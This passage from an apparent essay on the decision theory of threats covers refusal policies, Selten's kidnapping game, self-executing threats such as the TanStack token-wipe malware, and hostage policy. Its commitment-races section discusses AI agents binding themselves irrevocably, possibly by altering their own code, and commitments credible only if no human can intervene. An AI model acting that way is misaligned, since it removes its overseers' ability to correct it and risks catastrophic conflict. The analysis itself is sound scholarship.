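The laboratory followers simply believed what they were told. If threateners do the same (*β* = 1), a target is better off refusing under exactly the same condition on *u* and *ε*. At 5 percent undeterred and 1 percent noise, the target loses 595 by refusing and about 990 by conceding, so it has no reason to switch. Credulous threateners make more mistaken threats, but they also give the target a reason to keep refusing, because they would notice if it started conceding.

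### Threateners who have to pay to look

Finding out a target's policy usually takes some effort. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, if observing the leader's move takes even a little effort, the outcome is the same as if nobody could see it. A follower who is certain of the move won't bother to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to stick to a burdensome commitment. They also find that commitment regains its value if players are somewhat less than fully rational.

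Checking whether Bob will refuse is worth little to Alice when she is already nearly sure of the answer. If she is 99 percent sure that he will refuse, checking gives her a 1 percent chance of discovering that she could gain $1,000, so she would pay at most $10 for it. If she is 99 percent sure that he will pay, checking gives her a 1 percent chance of avoiding a $500 loss, so it is worth $5. She would pay the most, about $333, when she is two-thirds sure that he will refuse, because she is then indifferent between threatening him and not.

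Threats again allow a mixed solution, like the one Felix Várdy found in 2004 for games with a limited number of options. Suppose that checking costs Alice $20. If people in Bob's position refuse 98 percent of the time, she expects to gain exactly $20 from checking, so she may or may not check. Bob has reason to keep refusing only if enough people like her check. If he conceded, he would save *u*(*d* − *c*) on the undeterred but attract threats from every responsive threatener who noticed. In the running example with 5 percent undeterred, the saving equals the loss from these added threats when about 47 percent of responsive threateners would notice the change.

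This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that refusing loses even when 90 percent of responsive threateners are aware of it, but the two results differ in what the unaware threateners expect. In the earlier calculation, they expect the target to pay, as most strangers might if most targets do pay. If they expect it to refuse, they stay away without checking, and the target has to worry only about those who check. With 90 percent aware, either expectation can sustain itself, because the same target does best by doing whatever strangers expect.

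Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyze a business version of this situation, in which a follower sees the leader's move with a known probability and otherwise sees nothing. In their example, the leader commits if that probability is at least three-quarters, doesn't commit if it is below two-thirds, and randomizes in between. Commitment can therefore work even when the follower might not see the move, provided that a follower who does see it can't choose to ignore it.

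### Policies that threateners have to predict

Many targets never announce a policy, so a threatener must predict what they will do. A threatener with a poor model of the target is in the same position as one who hasn't heard of its policy. If she mistakes a refuser for a conceder with probability *ε*, and otherwise predicts correctly, then *q* is 1 − *ε*. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example is an unaware threatener in this sense, and refusing became too expensive once the blackmailer's error rate exceeded one in a thousand.

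Errors in the other direction also weaken the case for refusing. When a predictor mistakes a conceder for a refuser, it leaves the conceder alone, so the conceder gets some of the protection of refusing without having to refuse. The worse the predictions, the less a target's actual policy affects how many threats it receives.

A criminal may also predict the behavior of a whole group, assuming, for example, that hospitals pay or that local councils don't. A hospital that decides to refuse then doesn't deter the criminal until he updates his forecast for hospitals in general, and in the meantime it suffers the full harm. A council that quietly pays still benefits from the other councils' reputation for refusing. A rule that binds the whole group can therefore deter such a criminal when a single member's decision to refuse can't.

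Threateners can also infer a target's policy from its past behavior. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies leaders whose followers must do this from a limited number of past moves, and finds that the best commitment under perfect observation can be far from the best in this setting. Finely balanced policies are the most vulnerable, because a small error in the follower's estimate can change her response. A policy of always refusing can tolerate larger errors, at least against someone like Alice, who makes no threat once she thinks a refusal is more than two-thirds likely.

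The number of refusals needed to deter her depends on what carrying out the threat would cost her. Suppose she initially regards every frequency of refusal as equally likely, then learns that Bob has refused all *n* threats so far. The standard estimate of the chance that he will refuse the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Two refusals bring this to 75 percent, which is enough to deter her. If carrying out the threat would cost her only $10, it takes a hundred refusals. A target that deters people well will rarely build such a record, because it receives few threats to refuse.

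## Threateners who are irrational or gain from the harm itself

Some people threaten a refuser even though they know the policy and believe it. A drunk may demand money from Bob because he is sure he can make Bob crack. A kidnapper who planned his crime sensibly may lose his temper when the family refuses and kill the hostage, though this gains him nothing and lengthens his prison sentence. A blackmailer may have a secret that a newspaper would buy, so she makes money even if Bob won't pay. These people differ in how they respond to a policy of refusing and in what a payment achieves, so they shouldn't all be called undeterrable.

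| Threatener | Does a known policy of refusing deter the threat? | Would conceding prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges his interests when he threatens | Not reliably | Usually, but he may also come to his senses after a refusal |
| Carries out the threat in anger | Yes, if he was thinking clearly when he chose his victim | Usually |
| Gains from the harm | Only if the gain wouldn't cover the trouble of preparing it | Only if holding off stays worth more than the harm |

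Refusing the drunk does little harm if he sobers up before he acts. In the running example, the target loses 10 by conceding and 100 if the threat is carried out. If one in twenty such people carries out the threat, refusing loses 5 on average, half as much as conceding. A target who suspects this kind of mistake does well to stall, which even someone who refuses every threat can do.

Misjudgment can persist, though. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. The models still threatened each other, although consistent refusal should have given them little reason to. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides were credible. This is only weak evidence of misjudgment, because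 backing down would have been very damaging in some scenarios, and a threat may have been a reasonable gamble.

### Selten's kidnapping game

The kidnapping game that Reinhard Selten published in 1976, and that Cartwright and colleagues adapted to ransomware, has a kidnapper who is irrational at only one point. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out the original before extending it. The kidnapper first decides whether to take a hostage at all. If he does, he demands a ransom *D*, and the family offers an amount *C* between zero and *D*. He then kills the hostage in anger with probability

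*α* = *a*(1 − *C*/*D*)

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes his temper. Paying in full removes the risk, offering half the demand halves it, and offering nothing exposes the hostage to the full risk *a*. If he keeps his temper, he chooses calmly between releasing the hostage for *C* and killing the hostage for no money. Finally, the police catch him with probability *q*. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back and he suffers a loss of *X*. The punishment for killing is at least as heavy.

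A calm kidnapper always releases the hostage, since killing forfeits the ransom and can only add to his troubles. The family therefore has to worry only about his anger. Let the hostage's death be a loss of *W* = 100 to the family, let *a* be 0.25, and ignore the police for now. Offering nothing loses 25 on average. The family does best to pay any demand up to 20 in full. If he demands 25, its best offer is 12.5, which leaves a 12.5 percent chance that he kills the hostage. Above about 33, it does best to offer nothing. The kidnapper foresees all this, so he demands 20, the family pays, and the hostage goes free. In general, his best demand is

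*D* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] · *W*/(1 − *q*).

If the police catch one kidnapper in ten, this demand rises from 20 to about 22, because the family expects to get its money back one time in ten and is willing to pay more. The kidnapper still collects 20 on average, but he now also risks prison. He takes a hostage only if *aW*/(1 + *a*) is greater than *qX*, which in this example means that he counts prison as a loss of less than 200.

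Now suppose the family never pays and the kidnapper knows it. He would collect nothing, risk arrest, and risk committing a murder he would regret. His expected payoff is negative however hot his temper is, so he looks for another family. He would act irrationally only after taking a hostage, and he is still rational when he decides whether to take one, so he counts as a responsive threatener. The family does have to commit in advance to not paying, because once he has the hostage, paying 20 is better than a one-in-four chance of losing 100.

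If someone kidnaps a member of this family anyway, perhaps by mistake, the family loses 25 on average by refusing, instead of the 20 it would lose by paying. If a kidnapper with the same temper asks for only 2, the family still loses 25 on average by refusing but would lose only 2 by paying, so the break-even share falls from 80 percent to 8 percent. Refusing is worst compared with paying when a trivial payment would have calmed a dangerous person, as with Parfit's bomber and his coconut.

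A state that never pays gets the same protection against kidnappers who want the state's money, but its refusal does much less against those who plan to collect from the family, unless the state also stops the family from paying. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping rarer but may have unintended effects on how many hostages die and how long abductions last. Selten's game suggests one way this could happen. If the kidnapper doesn't know how little the family can raise and demands 20 when it has only 10, the hostage has a 12.5 percent chance of dying even if the family offers everything it has. A half-enforced ban might produce many such cases, since it reduces what families can pay without convincing kidnappers that they will get nothing.

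Selten assumed the formula for *α*, and nobody has measured it. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the anger might come from the kidnapper's belief that the family can pay and chooses not to. In that case, a family that visibly cannot pay would be in less danger than one that refuses to, so binding steps that put the money out of reach would work better than declaring a resolve not to pay. They also suggest a variant in which some risk remains even after full payment. If that risk were 5 percent, and the risk after no payment were 30 percent, paying would still reduce the risk by 25 percentage points, as in the original example.

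### Chasing killers harder than kidnappers

Selten gave the police the same chance of catching the kidnapper whether or not he killed the hostage. Iqbal and colleagues replace this with two probabilities, *q*₀ after a release and *q*₁ after a killing. They also let the family's loss depend on whether the police catch the killer. It is *W*₁ if he stays free and *W*₂ if they catch him. The best demand becomes

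*D* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] · [(1 − *q*₁)*W*₁ + *q*₁*W*₂]/(1 − *q*₀).

As long as *q*₁ is at least as high as *q*₀, a calm kidnapper still prefers to release the hostage. If *q*₀ is higher, he may not. Suppose he discovers, after the kidnapping, that the hostage can identify him, so the police would catch him half the time after a release but only a tenth of the time after a killing. Suppose also that he loses 100 if imprisoned after a release, 150 if imprisoned after a killing, and 1 if he kills without being caught. With a ransom of 20, his expected loss is 40 if he releases the hostage and about 16 if he kills. He would prefer release only if the ransom were more than 68. Paying a modest demand therefore doesn't save the hostage, even though the kidnapper isn't acting out of anger.

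Iqbal and colleagues recommend spending police resources on raising *q*₁. This keeps *q*₁ above *q*₀, and it lowers the ransom if the family finds some consolation in the killer's capture. (The paper describes the ransom as rising in some passages and falling in others, but its formula gives a fall whenever *W*₁ is greater than *W*₂.) The fall may be small. With *W*₁ at 100, *W*₂ at 90, *a* at 0.25 and *q*₀ at 0.1, raising *q*₁ from 10 to 60 percent lowers the demand from 22 to about 21.

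Catching kidnappers who release their hostages usually does more to prevent kidnappings of families that pay than catching kidnappers who kill them. Each percentage point added to *q*₀ lowers the kidnapper's payoff by a hundredth of *X*. A point added to *q*₁ lowers it by a hundredth of *a*(*W*₁ − *W*₂)/(1 + *a*), because in equilibrium he never kills anyone and a higher *q*₁ hurts him only by reducing the ransom. Since *a* is below 1, the loss from *q*₁ is larger only if *W*₁ − *W*₂ is more than twice *X*. Against a family that refuses, *q*₁ matters more directly, since the kidnapper has to consider that he may lose his temper and kill the hostage. Once he loses his temper, neither probability restrains him, because *α* depends only on the offer.

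### When the threatener profits from the harm

Paying an angry threatener can remove her reason to do harm. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) considers a threatener who never gets angry and can't bind herself either to do the harm if the target refuses or to hold off if he pays. She can do the harm only once. If doing it would leave her worse off, her threat fails, for the same reason that Alice backs down when she is free to choose. If she would gain from it, the outcome depends on whether she can repeat the threat after a payment.

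Suppose the blackmailer could sell the secret to the newspaper for 10, and its publication would cost Bob 100. If Bob could buy the only copy, any price between 10 and 100 would suit them both. But if she can keep a copy, she can take his money and still sell the story. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, she would sell it in the last round whether or not Bob paid, so he won't pay then. Since she can't expect a payment in the last round, she would sell it in the round before, and so on back to the start. Shavell and Spier find that in this case the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat.

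With no final round, they find an equilibrium in which the victim keeps paying and the prospect of more money keeps the threatener quiet. If the blackmailer values each payment at 90 percent of the one before it, future payments of 1 per round are worth 9 to her, which isn't quite enough to make her give up 10, but payments of 1.2 are. Paying 1.2 per round costs Bob about 12 in total, if he discounts the future as she does, and saves him 100. If a target says he will pay only once, he loses the payment and she then has no reason to wait.

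Refusing can still deter her before she has the secret. If digging it up costs 15, the newspaper's 10 won't cover that, so she will dig only if she expects Bob to pay. Once she has the secret, she has already spent the 15, and his refusal no longer helps. Refusing has no such early effect on the bank that can foreclose at a profit, because it made its loan for other reasons, or on a kidnapper who mainly wants publicity.

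Refusing loses no more than paying when the threatener would do the harm either way, as with Zartman's absolute terrorists. Suppose that 20 of the 100 potential threateners in the running example are undeterred. If a payment would stop all of them, refusing loses 2,000 and conceding loses 1,000. If 10 of them would take the money and do the harm anyway, conceding also loses 2,000. Refusing therefore does worse than conceding only when more than 10 percent of the potential threateners are undeterred but would stop if paid. A target has no reason to pay just because many of its enemies are fanatics, though it may have one if a much smaller number are short-tempered people with modest demands.

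### Pretending to be irrational

If targets give in to people who are dangerous when refused, others will pretend to be dangerous. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible. One is to appear irrational. Two others, binding oneself and putting up forfeits, are deliberate commitments, and the fourth is to leave the victim unsure of what would be rational.

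Pretending becomes less profitable as it spreads. Suppose that violent kidnappers have an *a* of 0.5, so that a family would pay them up to 33 for a hostage worth 100. If there is one harmless pretender for each violent kidnapper and families can't tell them apart, the average *a* is 0.25 and families pay up to 20. With three pretenders for each violent kidnapper, they pay up to 11. Pretenders also risk prison. Suppose the police catch one kidnapper in ten, and prison is as bad for him as losing 100. With one pretender for each violent kidnapper, a pretender gains 10 on average when the family pays and loses 10 on average when it doesn't, so he needs half of families to pay to break even. With three, he needs about nine in ten. The objection is much stronger for ransomware, because criminals rarely face punishment and lose almost nothing when a bluff fails.

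A pretender may also have to do some real damage to stay convincing. In *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021) change Selten's formula so that a criminal who gets no offer always abandons the victim's files, reasoning that he has less cause to hold back than a hostage-taker. If he knew exactly what the files were worth, he would gain by being as aggressive as possible. But he has to estimate their value, and when he guesses too high, his aggression loses him ransoms. At the most profitable level of aggression, he turns down an offer of nine-tenths of his demand about 39 percent of the time and earns 0.304 of the files' value. If he doubles his aggression parameter, he still earns 0.284. Because he loses fairly little by being too aggressive, victims can't count on greed to make criminals gentle. The model leaves out the damage to his reputation.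 Cartwright and colleagues point out that victims who post on web forums will probably say only that they lost their files, not that they haggled, which makes it hard for a criminal to seem both ruthless toward refusers and reliable toward payers.

Even a small chance that an attacker is irrational can lead to wars between rational leaders, because rational attackers may pretend to be irrational. In *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015), one country can attack another, which then surrenders or retaliates. After retaliation, a rational attacker accepts an armistice, while a crazy one always chooses total war. If there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker is crazy, and the defender only slightly prefers an armistice to surrender, a rational attacker pretends to be crazy about 10 percent of the time, and the defender retaliates against about 91 percent of attacks. War breaks out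 with a probability of about 10 percent, and in about nine out of ten of these wars both leaders are rational.

The defender in this example can't settle on always surrendering or always retaliating. If it always surrendered, every rational attacker would pretend to be crazy. If it always retaliated, only crazy attackers would attack, so the defender would rather surrender. Instead, it retaliates often enough that a rational attacker does no better by pretending than by keeping the peace. Acharya and Grillo find that pretending can become profitable when the other side already thinks a leader is fairly likely to be crazy. The objection therefore rules out giving in to everyone who seems irrational, but it doesn't establish that a target should refuse them all.

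Leaders who have tried to seem mad offer some further evidence. *Crazy like a Fox?*, which describes itself as the first large-scale test of the idea, measures leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and finds that such a reputation harms general deterrence, meaning a leader's ability to discourage challenges in the first place. A talk with the same main title, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, offers the explanation that a reputation for madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible. This applies to extortion as well, since people have less reason to pay someone who may hurt them anyway.

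Pretending to be irrational can also fail because the target doesn't understand what the threatener wants. In October 1969, Richard Nixon sent 18 bombers with nuclear weapons toward the Soviet Union, hoping that Moscow would think him capable of anything and press North Vietnam to negotiate. According to an article in Lawfare, the Soviets noticed the nuclear alert but couldn't tell what Nixon wanted, and may have thought he was warning them against a border war with China.

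## Threateners committed in advance and threats that carry themselves out

A threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out can still be believable if she seems irrational or if she gives up the power to withdraw it. A precommitted threatener gives up that power in advance, so she can't call off the threat when the target refuses. She may be calm and want only money, and she may regret the result of a refusal as much as the target does.

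Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, use a small game to show the advantage of committing in advance. One player has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would start a war over it. If the second player can first bind herself to start the war automatically unless she gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

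In games like this, a player who commits first can force the other to accept an outcome if she can threaten something the other likes even less, no matter how much the war would hurt the player making the threat. *The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 essay, makes the same point about a baron who threatens to reveal his affair with a countess. Each would lose 100 from the scandal, and he wants 10 for his silence. He could also threaten to burn down his palace and boil himself in tar, because if she is sure to pay, he never has to do any of it. Alice's $500 execution cost deterred her only because Bob might refuse.

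The baron's scheme works only if the countess treats his tactic as a fact she can't influence and he knows she does. The essay points out that they can't both be in his position, since they can't both be right that the other will adjust.

It therefore matters who commits first. A new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate deters an enemy who expects it. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation, and that its spies will read the letter. An order to retaliate would then bring on the attack, while an order not to retaliate would leave Britain vulnerable. They prove that once a player has a profitable commitment of this kind, another player can't undo it by adding a commitment at the end. A target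 therefore has to bind itself first, as Schelling warned.

### Devices that carry out the threat

A threatener can also make a self-executing threat, in which the harm follows automatically unless someone stops it, so nobody needs the resolve to carry it out. Landis and Schwartzbach mainly study smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that their creators can no longer control once they are running. Everyone can read these programs, so a victim can check that the threat is real. The paper compares two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, a seller can use a smart contract to force the buyer to dispute a delivery that did arrive, which costs the buyer a deposit, while the other is immune to this attack. A market's rules can therefore remove the benefit of committing to a threat, but the paper finds that checking a set of rules for this weakness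 is computationally intractable in general.

A recent piece of malware included a working device of this kind. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a group called TeamPCP broke into the system that publishes TanStack, a family of free software packages, on May 11, 2026. Within six minutes, TeamPCP had published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The attackers had hijacked the publishing system's own credentials, so the files carried valid signatures and, as Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* explains, passed every standard security check.

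The malware first copied passwords and access keys from a developer's computer and sent them to the attackers. One of these was a token for the victim's account on GitHub, where programmers store code. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the malware then saved the token next to a command from the attackers and set up a background program that the operating system keeps running. For 24 hours, this program checked with GitHub every 60 seconds whether the token still worked. According to the security company Akamai, if the victim had revoked the token, the program wiped the victim's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files.

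Revoking stolen credentials is the normal response to a theft, but here it was the refusal that triggered the harm. Conceding meant leaving the token active while the attackers kept using it. This protected the files, and it was only necessary until the program stopped checking after a day. Victims who knew about the program could also disable it before revoking the token, but those who didn't know would set it off by following the usual advice.

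No victim's policy could have prevented this, because every infected machine got the same program. SANS notes that just opening a copied code repository could run the malicious code, so even engineers investigating the attack were exposed. The worm's code became public on May 12, and Unit 42 reports that copycats soon followed. Copycats who reuse the code may make the same threat without having decided to.

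In an older case, a concession would have achieved less. Task & Purpose's *How An IED Found In A Nevada Casino ‘Defeated’ An FBI Bomb Squad in 1980* recounts how John Birges, who had lost most of his fortune gambling at Harvey's casino in Nevada, left a bomb there in 1980 with a three-page letter. The letter warned that the slightest movement would set the bomb off. According to the entertainment site We Got This Covered, the bomb had three timers and would explode even if the casino paid the $3 million Birges wanted. Payment would only buy instructions for moving the bomb somewhere safe first. The FBI tried to disarm it, and it went off. In Laughing Squid's *Former FBI Agent Recounts How They Defeated the ‘Undefeatable Bomb’*, an agent recalls severe damage to the building but no injuries, because there had been time to evacuate it.

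The table compares these devices with the program in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, which publishes a secret unless the target pays within a day.

| Device | What sets it off | What a concession still achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The blackmailer's program | A day without payment | It stops the harm |
| The token monitor | Revoking the stolen token | It saves the files, but the attackers keep their access |
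| The casino bomb | Timers, movement or tampering | It lets people move the bomb before it explodes |
| Orders to retaliate | A nuclear strike | Nothing after the strike |

Conceding is pointless if it no longer stops or reduces the harm. Otherwise, automation makes refusing more dangerous, because the threat no longer depends on a person who might lose interest or take pity. In the running example, a target loses 10 by conceding and 100 if the threat is carried out, so trying to disarm the device must succeed more than nine times in ten to do better than conceding. Evacuating the casino helped because it reduced the harm the bomb could do, even if disarming it failed.

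### The stone marked with a threat

Someone who has bound herself in this way no longer responds to argument. Mikhail Samin, who writes about decision theory, compares such a threatener to a stone with the word "Threat" written on it, and says the target should treat the stone as it would a person making the same threat. If targets give in whenever a threatener can't change its mind, threateners will make sure they can't change theirs, so refusing will reduce the number of such threats.

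Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, finds this puzzling. A driver will swerve to avoid a boulder rolling toward the car, or a charging animal too stupid to predict what drivers do. But if drivers swerve in these cases, other agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders or animals, or to avoid ever thinking about how a target might respond.

Samin replies that whether a boulder is a threat depends on why it is there. A natural boulder isn't rolling because drivers swerve, so swerving doesn't lead to more boulders. An agent that turned itself into a boulder because it expected some drivers to swerve is making a threat, even if it never considered this particular driver. Others suggest asking who benefits. For example, when a company sends an employee who has no authority to negotiate, the customer is still dealing with the company.

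A 2010 comment on *The Blackmail Equation* made nearly the same distinction. It proposed that the countess give in only to blackmailers who would have threatened even someone certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way.

This fits a distinction that Yudkowsky and Soares draw in functional decision theory. They argue that a good prediction of what an agent will do depends on the agent's decision, much as two working calculators must agree on a sum, while a disease that happens to be common among smokers doesn't depend on anyone's decision to smoke. A natural boulder is like the disease. A threat made by someone who expected people like the target to pay is more like the prediction, so the target should consider how many such threats there would be if people like the target refused.

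To use this, the target needs to work out what would have been different if its decision procedure had given another answer. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate that. He has also called advice of this kind "insane", according to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay that describes the debate as an impasse. The essay suggests reading the advice as guidance on which commitments to make. On that reading, refusing the stone can be a good policy even if the refusal itself is a disaster, which is close to what Parfit thought about the coconut.

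The target also has to see where the stone came from, and a threatener has every reason to hide it. A comment on the 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that hiding it is self-defeating. If people hoping to profit make most of the stones that carry demands, targets will suspect all such stones and refuse. But this depends on how common stones not made for profit are.

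### How many committed threateners a refuser can afford

Suppose the target already refuses anyone who can still back down, and that such people do back down, so this costs nothing. It only has to decide what to do about committed threateners. Let *v* be the share of potential threateners who are committed whatever the target does, and *w* the share who commit only because it works. For each potential threatener, refusing both groups loses *v·d* on average, and conceding to both loses (*v* + *w*)·*c*. Refusing is better if

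*v*/(*v* + *w*) < *c*/*d*.

This is the earlier break-even rule applied to committed threateners alone. In the running example, *c*/*d* is 10 percent. If *w* is 30 percent, the target's losses for every 100 potential threateners are:

| Policy toward committed threateners | *v* = 2% | *v* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all of them | 200 | 500 |
| Concede to all of them | 320 | 350 |
| Concede only to those who were committed anyway | 20 | 50 |

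Refusing everyone is the better of the two policies when *v* is 2 percent and the worse when *v* is 5 percent, and they break even at about 3.3 percent. The last row shows Samin's policy, carried out by a target that can always tell a natural boulder from an artificial one. If some of the people who commit for profit can pass as natural boulders, the target pays them too. When *v* is 2 percent, Samin's policy does better than refusing everyone as long as fewer than 60 percent of the people who commit for profit can pass. When *v* is 5 percent, it does better even if all of them can.

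Dai worries that *w* won't stay at 30 percent. If people learn that a target gives in to boulders, more of them will become boulders. At a *v* of 5 percent, refusing everyone again loses less than giving in to everyone once *w* exceeds 45 percent. A target that considers only the boulders it faces today may therefore give in too readily.

The opposite mistake is to count someone in *w* who wouldn't respond to this target's refusal. The TanStack attackers may have included their device because it works on victims in general, but one firm's refusal wouldn't have changed their minds, so for that firm they belong in *v*. When *v* is 2 percent and *w* is 30 percent, refusing is the better policy for the firm only if fewer than about 4 percent of the people counted in *w* actually belong in *v*. Samin would still refuse them, which makes sense if enough other targets reason the same way and refuse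 together. A target that refuses alone suffers the harm without reducing the number of threats.

Devices that do their harm even after a payment can also reverse the result. When *v* is 5 percent and nothing can stop two of the five threats, conceding loses 550 instead of 350, slightly more than refusing.

### Racing to commit first

Nobody has measured *v* or *w*, but there is an argument that advanced AI systems might produce many commitments that no longer change in response to what anyone else does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by the consequences they expect, even when someone's bad behavior created their options. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head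 toward each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. An agent moves second if it already knows about the other's commitment, or has worked it out, when it chooses, regardless of which agent acted earlier in time. Thinking longer is risky because an agent may figure out that the other side won't back down and then feel obliged to adjust. So agents have a reason to commit early, while they still know very little.

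In Kokotajlo's example of how this could go wrong, two AI systems each decide to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are mathematical rules for dividing the gains from a deal, and they can give different answers. Years later the systems meet, each makes what it considers a reasonable request, and they end up at war, though neither set out to extort anything. A commitment to refuse threats can therefore lead to disaster if the two sides disagree about what a threat is, and the line between a threat and a fair demand is vague even in simple cases.

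Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but thinks the stakes justify working on it. Damaging threats are fairly rare among people today, which could mean the problem is exaggerated, but he replies that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't commit to it. An AI system might be able to alter its own code to bind itself. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation.

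*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that people may have good reasons to want AI agents that can make commitments, since promises are useful between parties who don't trust each other. The same ability makes threats credible. An agent's commitments may also be credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives people a reason to hand over more control to the agent.

Some decision theorists think updateless agents would avoid the race, because they already act as their earlier selves would have wanted to bind them to act. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) agrees that this might prevent some foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent that hadn't thought of a fairer deal. But being updateless doesn't remove the reason to race. If both agents protect their bargaining power by ignoring what they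 know about each other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

Suppose that a driver in Chicken scores 1 for winning, −1 for swerving alone, and −10 for a crash. He should keep going only if he is more than 90 percent sure that the other driver will swerve. Two drivers who are each 95 percent sure will both keep going and crash. Neither has reasoned incorrectly, but they started from beliefs that can't both be right. DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that advanced agents will start from the same beliefs.

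The same objection applies to refusing threats. A refuser expects the threatener to learn its policy and respond by not threatening it. But the refuser doesn't let its own policy depend on the threatener's, to avoid being exploited. DiGiovanni asks why the threatener shouldn't do the same, and commit to her threat without checking the target's policy because she expects most targets to give in.

The threatener has the advantage when neither side can learn or predict anything about the other's policy. Suppose Alice and Bob are in this position. Refusing then gains Bob nothing. If Alice hasn't committed herself, he loses nothing under either policy, and if she has, he loses $10,000 by refusing instead of $1,000 by giving in. Alice, as before, should commit unless she thinks a refusal is more than two-thirds likely. A policy of refusing helps Bob only to the extent that Alice's expectations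 depend on what he, or people like him, would do.

Other differences favor targets. They can band together, and DiGiovanni notes that fair demands are safer to make than aggressive ones because more agents will accept them. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but doubts they always will, because some AI systems may have values so unlike ours that they find the risk of a fight worth taking.

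*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do better. It says an agent can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided that it doesn't look at the other side's commitment until it has made its own. It also argues that simple agents that win by committing instantly exist mostly in thought experiments. Real ones, it says, are either too stupid to have any power or were created by something smarter, which is the party to bargain with.

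The essay illustrates its solution with two agents dividing a pie. Each commits to a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each agent destroys whatever the other holds above the share its own demand left over, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. The second penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent would lose nothing by demanding 70 percent in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30.

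If both sides demand *D* percent, each ends up with a share *x* that satisfies

*x* = (100 − *D*) − (*D* − *x*)/2,

which gives *x* = 200 − 3*D*. Two agents that each demand 51 percent end up with 47 percent, as the essay calculates. At 60 percent each they would keep 20 percent, and at two-thirds each they would destroy the whole pie. The rule therefore works well if the agents have similar ideas of what is fair. A pie has an obvious midpoint, but in a case of extortion the target thinks that the fair payment is zero and the threatener obviously doesn't, so the overlap could be large.

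Within days of publishing the essay, its author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent that commits without looking could make an exception for anyone who became a stone before learning of the exception, and give in to them. This saves it from fighting such stones and doesn't encourage anyone to become one, since a person who does so because of the exception doesn't qualify. But then an agent can win by turning itself into a stone, as long as it doesn't know that this works. Such an agent has committed in the hope of gain, like the people in *w*, but no refusal could have influenced it, so the target has to count it in *v*.

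## What hostage-taking shows about deterrence and its cost

Hostage-taking is the closest thing to a test of how many threateners a policy of refusing fails to deter. The United States and Britain say they never pay terrorists. Several other European governments deny paying but reportedly do. Researchers have compared how often kidnappers take each country's citizens and what happens to those hostages, with conflicting results. According to Good Authority, a political science site, several think-tank reports suggest that refusing doesn't deter hostage-taking, while a limited academic literature suggests that concessions encourage it.

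### How the United States came to refuse

The American no-concessions policy began mainly as a way to stop other governments from leaving Washington to do the bargaining, rather than as an attempt at deterrence. Jenkins (2018) traces its history in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the RAND Corporation. When Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, Washington's position was that Brazil had to do whatever would free him. Brazil released 15 prisoners, then 40 the next year for the German ambassador and later 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused when its own guerrillas demanded 150 prisoners for Dan Mitrione, an American public safety adviser, and they killed him. Washington had urged Uruguay to negotiate, and had even considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information.

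Jenkins writes that the general U.S. policy of refusing hostage-takers' demands began as President Nixon's answer to a press conference question about one crisis. In March 1973, the terrorist group Black September seized several diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about this demand, Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and within hours killed two Americans and a Belgian.

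The policy covers only the American government, so families and companies can pay ransoms, and other governments can make concessions to free Americans. President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government would not prosecute families for paying. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration broke the policy by secretly selling arms to Iran, which was supposed to get hostages in Lebanon released in return. As the kidnappers let some Americans go, they took others, so they still had people to trade.

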